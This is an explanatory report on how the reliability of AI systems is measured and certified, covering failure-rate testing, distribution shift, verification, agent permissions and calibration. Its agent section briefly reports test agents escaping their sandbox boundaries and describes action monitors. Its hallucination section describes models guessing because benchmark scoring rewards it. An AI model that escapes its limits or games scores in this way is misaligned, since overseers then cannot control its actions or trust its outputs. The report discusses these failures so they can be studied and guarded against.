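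Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation by multiplying the standard error by √2.03, which gives 0.016. The 95% interval for Waymo's trend then runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%. The unadjusted interval only just included zero, so Waymo's improvement was already borderline, and after the adjustment the data clearly can't establish it. Cruise and Pony AI still showed real improvement after the same adjustment. The method widens the uncertainty but doesn't explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor Waymo before reporting any progress.

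Wrong labels can bias the result in either direction. If the reviewing radiologists notice only 80% of the urgent patients whom the model releases, the hospital needs 3,744 scans without a recorded failure, and it has to know that the radiologists' detection rate is 80%. If they wrongly mark one harmless scan in 1,000 as urgent, a perfect model would appear to fail about three times in 2,995 scans and would pass the zero-failure test only about 5% of the time. Testing more scans doesn't help with this second error, and stricter claims require more accurate labels.

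A change to the system interrupts the count. If the model fails on scan 2,000 and the vendor repairs it, the hospital can't simply add the first 1,999 successes to the next 996. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is a long period of use without a failure arising from it.

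### Ways to need fewer tests

Most of the 2,995 scans in the hospital's test can't reveal a failure, because the failure is releasing a patient who has an urgent finding, and most patients don't have one. If 3% do, the sample contains only about 90 of them. The hospital could instead draw urgent scans at random from its archive. At 3%, a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 scans is equivalent to 1 in 30 urgent scans, so the bound requires 89 urgent scans. That number depends on the 3% being right. In an emergency department where 20% of patients have an urgent finding, the same limit would require 598 urgent scans.

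#### Tests aimed at likely failures

The hospital can go further and test most heavily where it expects failures, then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose that faint bleeds make up 0.5% of all scans and clearer urgent findings 2.5%. The hospital tests 400 of each:

| Kind of case | Share of all scans | Missed in the test | Contribution per 1,000 scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
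| Faint bleeds | 0.5% | 24 of 400 | 0.30 |
| Clearer urgent findings | 2.5% | 2 of 400 | 0.125 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.425 per 1,000 scans. These 800 cases give about as precise an estimate as 38,000 random scans would. But the hospital has to know what share of scans each kind of case makes up, and the cases it tests must be typical of their kind. If faint bleeds really made up 2% of scans and clearer findings 1%, the same test results would mean 1.25 failures per 1,000, which is over the limit.

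The hospital's tests must also include every kind of case in which the model might fail. Weighting can correct for testing too many faint bleeds, but not for leaving out a kind of case. Image classifiers mostly make mistakes on different images than people do, so the hospital should still choose some test cases at random.

Accelerated testing makes failures appear sooner than they would in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this: running more cases, supplying harder inputs, and creating harsher surroundings, such as bad weather or faulty software tools. Harder inputs and harsher surroundings show where a system breaks, but testers can't use them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use unless they can relate the test conditions to ordinary conditions. For metal parts, they can often use physics to do this. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually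 has no such relation, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

Poor systems are much easier to detect. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a car has a 95% chance of crashing within its first 1,000 miles. The researchers also found dangerous situations they had not known about, which is useful even if the estimated rate is wrong.

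#### Prior evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence before testing, such as results from an earlier version or a good record with similar products, and Bayesian inference can combine this with the test results. But they can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements they can defend, then calculates with the least favourable set of probabilities that fits those statements.

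Suppose the hospital can defend a probability θ that the model fails at most once in 10,000 scans. In the least favourable case, the model fails exactly that often with probability θ, and otherwise only just exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. After n scans without a failure, the odds that it meets the limit are:

θ / (1 − θ) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

A 95% probability of meeting the limit requires odds of 19 to 1:

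| Belief before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Scans needed without a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Starting with a 50% belief that the model meets the limit doesn't reduce the number of scans below 2,995. The comparison is inexact, because the 95% here is the probability that the model meets the limit, whereas in the zero-failure bound it is how often the test would reject a model at the limit. A 90% belief cuts the number of scans by more than two-thirds, but most of the assurance then comes from the belief, which needs its own evidence.

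A development method's good record may not be enough to justify a claimed failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n projects, someone with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of only 92%, and the calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. That resemblance is hard to establish for an AI model trained by a new method or on new data.

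#### Extrapolation to rare behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a method for systems that will receive far more requests than anyone can test. A language model may give a harmful answer to a particular request only once in a million attempts, so a tester who tries the request a few times will almost certainly see nothing wrong. The method estimates that probability for each request in a test set and looks at the largest estimates. In the paper's experiments, the largest estimates rose predictably as the number of requests grew.

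Suppose the highest probability of producing the harmful answer is 1 in a million among 10 requests, 1 in 100,000 among 100, and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. If the trend continued, a million requests would include one that produces it 1 time in 10. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

This requires that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones and that the trend holds beyond the data. Butler and Finelli objected to the same extrapolation in models of debugging, because a curve that fits at moderate failure rates may not hold at very low ones, and checking this requires the long test the curve was meant to replace. The objection is weaker here because developers can compare a forecast with what happens once the model is in service. Until then, a forecast of trouble is a good reason to delay a release, but a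 reassuring forecast is weaker evidence than a completed test.

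## The operating conditions a certificate can cover

The hospital's 2,995 test scans are evidence about patients and machines like those in the sample. The operating envelope defines the conditions under which that evidence applies. Pan and colleagues include in it the inputs, users and tools, any drift the owner expects over time, and any deliberate attempts to fool the system.

### Writing an envelope for the scan reader

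An envelope is only useful if somebody can check whether a case falls inside it. "Typical outpatients" would leave the hospital and the vendor to argue after every failure. A better version for the scan model might be:

| Condition | Inside the envelope | How the hospital checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner | The clinic's two current machines at their present settings | Details stored with each image |
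| Patient | Adult outpatients without recent surgery | Patient record |
| Image quality | Full area in view, blur below a set limit | Automatic test before the model reads the scan |
| Software | The tested versions of the model and the scanner software | Comparison of version numbers every morning |
| Urgent findings | At most 4% of scans | Doctors' review of a random sample each month |

A scan from the wrong machine or the wrong kind of patient goes to a doctor and counts as a referral. The condition on urgent findings applies to the whole clinic rather than to individual scans. At the 2% miss rate assumed earlier, the model reaches the hospital's limit when 5% of patients have an urgent finding (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001), so setting the boundary at 4% leaves a small margin.

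The claim also has to specify whether the limit applies to the clinic on average or to each part of it. Suppose 90% of scans come from one machine, where the model releases 0.5 urgent cases per 1,000, and 10% come from another, where it releases 4. The average is 0.85, which is within the limit, but patients on the second machine face four times the tolerated risk. If the hospital wants the limit to hold on each machine, it needs 2,995 failure-free scans from each.

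### Three ways conditions can change

Let x be a scan and y the right answer, urgent or not. Statisticians distinguish changes in the inputs, in how common each answer is, and in the relation between the two:

| Change | What stays the same | Example for the scan reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift: P(x) changes | P(y given x) | A new scanner produces grainier images |
| Label shift: P(y) changes | P(x given y) | Another clinic closes, and the share of urgent patients rises from 3% to 6% |
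| Concept shift: P(y given x) changes | P(x) | A new treatment makes it urgent to find small clots that doctors used to leave alone |

The correct answer for any given image stays the same when the images are grainier, but the model was trained on few such images and may misread them.

A rise in the share of urgent patients raises the failure rate, as in the earlier emergency-department example, and makes the model's stated probabilities too low. By Bayes' rule, a rise from 3% to 6% multiplies the odds of an urgent finding by (0.06/0.94) / (0.03/0.97), or about 2.1, so a patient to whom the model assigns a 2% risk now has a risk of about 4%. The hospital can correct the probabilities with the same formula if it knows the new share.

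The new treatment is the most awkward case. If 3 in 1,000 patients have a small clot and the model releases them all, as it was trained to, the failure rate rises by 3 per 1,000 on the day the guideline changes, even though the images and the model have not changed. Pan and colleagues list rising errors with stable inputs as a sign of this kind of drift. The hospital will see that sign only if its doctors keep labelling a sample of scans.

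### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

In practice, different kinds of change usually happen together, as they did when hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

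*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis, and found that Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

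Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which doctors don't find clinically meaningful. So the same patient could count as a sepsis case under one definition but not the other.

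A later comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common. Higher prevalence alone can't explain this, because the AUC compares sick patients with well ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The patients in those hospitals must have differed in other ways too.

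Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
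| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a certificate that set the alert score at 37 would have been right for Emory and badly wrong for Michigan, where that score would catch fewer than 60% of cases, probably far fewer.

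Cases without a usable score matter just as much. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, the 60% therefore applies only to the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of all cases. The restriction is a sensible operating condition, but the hospital needs another way to protect the patients it excludes.

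Even these results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. Doctors saw the alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later define a case of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. Every site had also tuned the model, so nobody knows how it would perform without tuning. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found lower and more variable results in outside tests of several Epic tools than in Epic's own tests.

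### Storms missing from the training data

Weather allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can choose which past weather a model learns from. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) describes 25 separately trained copies of FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather. The researchers trained some copies on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For others, they removed every sample in which tropical air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all storms of categories 3 to 5. For the control copies, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023, all in category 5, the strongest.

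One of them was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour within a day. Almost all forecasts by the copies trained on strong storms reached category 5 pressure, below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast by the copies trained without strong storms stayed above 980, and all of them first predicted that Lee would weaken. Nothing in these forecasts indicated that they were unreliable. The usual tests would not have exposed the problem either, because both groups of copies did about equally well on global weather and on weak storms.

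A simple range check would also have missed it. The training data for the copies without strong tropical storms still included equally low pressures from storms outside the tropics, where pressure and wind are related differently. Each reading could therefore lie within its familiar range while the combination was new. But copies whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean predicted that every test storm there would intensify, evidently because they had learned something from similar storms elsewhere. Whether a case is outside the envelope therefore depends on whether the underlying process is familiar, which is hard to write down as a list of limits.

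FourCastNet is an early model, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on heat, cold and wind that broke local records going back to 1979. The AI models mostly beat HRES, a leading European model that solves physical equations, on ordinary weather, but HRES beat them on the record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts had a ceiling near the most extreme weather in the training data. Part of this may instead be because these models give a single forecast and are trained to keep it close to the average of the possible outcomes.

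Probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts, avoid some of that averaging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the European physics-based ensemble. The best, FGN, gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, which the ensemble forecast better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports better results for a model also trained on a database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of track, intensity and size were ahead of the leading operational models' by a day or more on average.

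Neither of these studies withheld strong storms from training, so they don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment. They are good evidence that AI models can forecast severe storms similar to those they were trained on. A forecaster would still be wise to keep a physics-based model running for storms stronger than any on record.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If the hospital can't list every kind of unfamiliar scan in advance, it can try to recognise them as they arrive. A detector scores how unfamiliar each scan is, and the hospital refers any scan that scores above a threshold. Lohn describes some detectors that compare the scan with the training images, others that measure how the model's confidence is spread over the possible answers, and others that examine quantities inside the network.

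The scores of familiar and unfamiliar scans usually overlap, so any threshold will miss some unfamiliar scans or flag some familiar ones. If 10 in 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, it catches nine unfamiliar scans and misses one, but it also sends about 50 familiar scans to the doctors unnecessarily.

The model may still read an unfamiliar scan correctly. Lohn points out that detecting a departure from the training data does little to predict how the model will then perform. He also found that performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar, so there is no clear cutoff to detect. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) raises the related problem of new combinations. If the model has learned from young patients on both scanners but from old patients on only one, is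 an old patient on the other scanner unfamiliar, even if the model reads the scan well?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a detector trained only on familiar cases can't come close to the best possible result whatever unfamiliar cases turn up. The simplest reason is that unfamiliar cases can look the same as familiar ones. For example, a new disease might look exactly like a harmless cyst on a scan. The best detector would accept scans with apparent cysts if the disease is very rare, but refer them all if it is common. The training scans are identical in both situations, so no method that learns from them alone can make the right choice in both.

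Fang and colleagues also found that detection can be learned under some conditions, for instance when the possible shifts are sufficiently limited. A detector can therefore still be useful, but the certificate should name the shifts on which the detector was tested.

An image-only detector cannot detect the new treatment for small clots, because the images stay the same. A detector for the model that had learned the scanner-marker shortcut would also accept clinic scans, since half of that model's training scans came from a clinic. The hospital needs labelled samples for such cases, and some of the statistical guarantees discussed later can adjust to a shift as those labels arrive.

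The value of an alarm also depends on what can be done after it. The hospital can refer a strange scan to a doctor, and a driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver. A driverless car may have no such fallback, which is why Lohn considers detection less valuable as automation increases.

### Proof as an alternative to sampling

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, while a test on a sample leaves open what happens on the inputs nobody tried. The simple model from earlier weights each of its 10,000 pixels at 0.1 or −0.1, so changing every pixel by up to 0.004 can move the total by at most 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 4. If a scan's total is 5, no change of that size can bring it down to zero, where the answer would become "not urgent", so nobody needs to test the altered copies.

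Neural networks are harder to verify because they contain many units that pass on a positive input but output zero for a negative one. With 300 such units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, far too many to check one by one. Verification programs calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's value over the whole set of inputs, and split the problem into cases only where these bounds are too loose to settle it. The result is a proof that the rule holds, an input that breaks it, or no answer in the time allowed.

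The tasks in recent rounds of the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Some openly available language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16. Size is only part of the difficulty. A proof about an image classifier typically covers only small changes to one image, so a successful proof about VGG-16 doesn't verify the whole network.

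#### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that works for networks of any size, because it never looks inside them. It adds random noise to many copies of a scan, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. Small changes to the original scan then can't alter that answer, as long as they stay within a radius of

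R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, pA is the probability of the most common answer under noise, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a straight boundary separates the two answers. If noise carries 1% of the copies across that boundary, the scan lies 2.33 standard deviations from it, a distance of 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary allows a smaller change to alter the answer.

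The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, as in the earlier attack on the simple model, gives a distance of 1, which is inside the radius. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a patch of 100 pixels from black to white gives a distance of 10, which is outside it. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread over the whole scan but not a different scanner marker.

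The proof is also partly statistical, because the hospital has to estimate pA from noisy copies. If 299 copies all get the same answer, the zero-failure bound supports a pA of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Noise with σ = 0.5 could also easily hide a faint bleed. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues' method was both right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 on only 49% of images.

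#### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only the written specification. If the model releases a patient with an urgent finding, smoothing may prove that no small change to the scan would alter this decision, and the proof would be valid even though the decision is wrong.

The hospital would much rather have a proof that the model never releases an urgent patient, but nobody can define an urgent finding in terms of pixels. Verification is easier to use where engineers can state a requirement in measurable quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Valentin notes that traditional certification combines proofs with tests, and the scan model would need both. The hospital could prove that the model's answers are stable and use a random sample to estimate how often they are right.

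#### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from a system's outputs to their effects on the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a harmful outcome stays below a stated limit.

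For the hospital, the world model would have to describe how diseases appear on scans, how doctors respond to referrals and what happens to patients who go home. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that models of biological and social systems are nowhere near complete enough for strong guarantees of this kind. A proof is about symbols, so what it guarantees about the world depends on how well those symbols match the world. He also doubts that anyone can collect detailed enough data about the starting conditions.

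Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and they want that model to include its own uncertainty. This makes the guarantee less likely to be overstated, but somebody still has to show by observation that the uncertainty is wide enough, so the problem of events missing from the data remains. The proposal seems most promising where people already have good models, as in software and some machinery, but it offers little help yet with reading scans.

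### Permitted actions for agents

The scan model can only release or refer. An agent that books follow-up appointments could also cancel them, open medical records or send messages, so its envelope has to state what it may do as well as which inputs it may receive. Pan and colleagues recommend writing this down as if for a junior member of staff. The document should list the permitted tools and targets, the prohibited actions, the conditions for stopping or asking for help, and the actions that need a person's confirmation. For example, the booking agent might be allowed to offer appointments but need confirmation before cancelling one.

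Instructions alone don't enforce these limits, because the agent may misread or ignore them. Pan and colleagues therefore want a separate program, which the agent cannot disable, to check each action before it takes effect. This lets the hospital block an agent's action outside the envelope, whereas it can't choose which scans reach the scan model.

Checking actions one at a time is not always enough. An agent may be allowed to open a record, copy it into a file and attach a file to a message, but together these steps can send a patient's data to a stranger. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring whole sequences. When one agent delegates work to another, they advise checking consequential actions against the original permission, because a summary passed along the chain may have distorted it.

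The test environment needs the same limits. In several security tests reported in 2026, agents got past the intended boundaries and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues count such incidents as reliability failures because the agents operated outside the test's stated limits. They recommend isolating test systems, blocking network access by default and listing the targets an agent may reach.

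Some agents can also change themselves by storing what they learn from experience. Pan and colleagues would treat every change an agent keeps as a new version that needs to qualify again. A hospital that can't repeat its tests that often would have to switch this kind of learning off.

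## Confidence in a single output

A failure rate describes how often the scan model is wrong over thousands of patients, but the hospital has to decide about each patient separately. If the model attached a trustworthy confidence to every answer, the hospital could act on the high-confidence answers and have a doctor read the other scans.

If the model's 95% confidence is accurate, one in 20 patients released at that confidence has an urgent finding. The hospital tolerates one such release in 1,000 scans, so it could release at most 20 patients in every 1,000 on that basis, even if the model made no other errors. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) points out that confidence needs to be accurate only around the value at which the decision changes. This hospital may decide differently at 99% and 99.9%, but it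 would send the patient to a doctor at either 60% or 70%.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, for instance 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

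ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is the same measure as the AUC used for the sepsis models, but it compares right and wrong answers instead of sick and healthy patients. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², and lower is better. The predictability measure for agents is based on this score.

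Here are three invented scan readers, each right on 970 of the same 1,000 scans:

| Confidence the reader attaches | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% to every scan | 0 | 0.029 | 0.50 |
| 99% to 900 scans (9 errors) and 79% to the other 100 (21 errors) | 0 | 0.026 | 0.81 |
| 60% to the same 900 scans and 40% to the same 100 | 0.39 | 0.178 | 0.81 |

The first reader has an ECE of zero even though its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE can miss this problem. A doctor who rereads the second reader's 100 low-confidence scans could catch up to 21 of its 30 errors. The two readers have almost the same Brier score because errors are so rare that confidence on the right answers dominates the average.

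The third reader has the worst ECE and Brier score but is easy to fix. The hospital can look up how often answers at each confidence level were right, then replace 60% with 99% and 40% with 79%. This is called recalibration. It doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so AUROC stays the same, and it can't help the first reader.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the same limit in four real language models. The confidence they stated in words had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, and recalibration cut this to between 0.005 and 0.032. But the AUROC stayed at 0.53 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim excellent calibration for a score that barely helps find errors.

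Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration within a group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have metal implants, and the first reader misreads 11 of their scans and 19 of the other 950. It is right on 78% of the patients with implants and 98% of the rest. Because it reports 97% confidence on every scan, it is overconfident by 19 points for the small group and underconfident by one point for the large one. These gaps cancel across all 1,000 patients, so ECE is still zero.

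The hospital would find this only by checking patients with implants separately, and it would miss a similar problem in any group it didn't think to check. Even with a separate check of 50 scans, it could only estimate that the accuracy for patients with implants was between about 65% and 90%.

### Where the confidence comes from

#### Output probabilities

A classifier's last step produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "release" scores 4 and "refer" scores 1, the probability of "release" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. Using this probability as the model's confidence requires no extra computation. If the confidence is too high, developers can divide all the scores by a constant that they choose using held-out cases. Dividing by 2 would lower the 95% to 82%.

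A language model assigns these probabilities to words rather than claims. A fact can be worded in many ways, so a low probability for one sentence doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty about the fact. Later training can also make the probabilities less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

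Reasoning creates another problem, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C becomes a very probable next word, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

#### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which works even if the vendor gives no access to the probabilities. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is only more text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. This is a position paper in favour of another kind of model, but its objection fits Michael and colleagues' finding that models, much like people, often state their confidence in multiples of 5%. Chat models did so in 91% of their answers and reasoning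 models in 61%. A model that rounds to 95% or 100% can't express the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

The point at which a model states its confidence also matters. Before reasoning, it can judge only the question, as *CALIBER* notes. Afterwards it can also take its reasoning into account, though it may not do so. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) therefore scores how far an image-reading model's stated confidence depends on what the model saw, how it reasoned and what it answered.

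#### Agreement between repeated samples

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that incompatible answers suggest the model lacks the knowledge to support any of them. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and the method also needs a way to judge which answers match.

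Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a cheap version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

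| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first three models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. That model had already declined to answer a third of the questions, so its remaining errors may have been the ones it was more likely to repeat. Repeated errors will pass any check of this kind, as the steady system's errors would.

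To use this method on an image classifier, the hospital would have to add randomness, for example by switching off random parts of the network on each pass.

#### Ensembles and internal activations

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, like the vendor's ten copies. The more they disagree about a scan, the lower the confidence. The vendor has to train every copy, and the hospital has to run them all. The method fails when the copies share an error, such as reliance on the scanner marker.

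Researchers can also judge an answer from the network's internal values, called activations. They record the activations on questions with known answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such signals of accuracy in language models. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but building one requires labelled cases and access to the network, which the vendor may refuse. Because a probe is a trained model, it can learn shortcuts and fail on unfamiliar cases.

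### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

An ensemble can help to separate the two kinds of uncertainty that a single "50%" leaves mixed. Let each copy i give a probability pᵢ that the scan is urgent, and let p be the average. Then:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first term on the right estimates uncertainty in the data, and the second estimates uncertainty in the model. If ten copies all give 50%, the total of 0.25 lies entirely in the first term. This suggests that the image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, as when a bleed is too small for the scanner to resolve. If five copies give 95% and five give 5%, the average is still 50%, but 0.20 of the 0.25 lies in the second term because the copies disagree. A doctor, or a model with more training data, might read the same image with confidence.

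The second term is least reliable on cases far from the training data, where the hospital needs it most. Training determines the copies' answers only on scans like those in the data. On other scans, the answers depend on what the copies have in common, such as the type of network, and the copies need not disagree. For example, the FourCastNet copies trained without strong storms agreed with one another about Hurricane Lee but were wrong.

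Output probabilities can rise as inputs get further from the training data. In a simple model whose scores are proportional to the pixel values, doubling the brightness of every pixel in a scan doubles the gap between the scores. A gap of 3 becomes 6, and the probability goes from 95% to 99.8%, even if no training scan was that bright. Recalibration won't reliably correct this, because the held-out cases used for it usually resemble the training cases.

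### Why language models guess

The language model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first round of training produces such errors and that the scoring of finished models rewards them.

#### Errors from the first round of training

In the first round, the model learns to match a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. They compare writing with a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do the sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever its probability is above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). The two tasks are then linked:

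error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The sorting error rate is measured on an even mixture of true training statements and random errors. The ratio of right to wrong answers is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the text. It is close to zero for a model that matches its text well.

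No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so a model can't tell which is right when a person's birthday was missing from its training text, and the formula implies that it must get some wrong when it writes. A statistical rule due to Alan Turing helps estimate how many: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

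A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text poorly and have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that a finished model should be poorly calibrated, meaning only that it should no longer match that text. Such a model can still state its confidence in its answers accurately.

#### Scores that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right improves the expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth might rate it below an answer with factual errors.

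Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but when Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and scored slightly higher, with 21.8% against 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

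"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each benchmark question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

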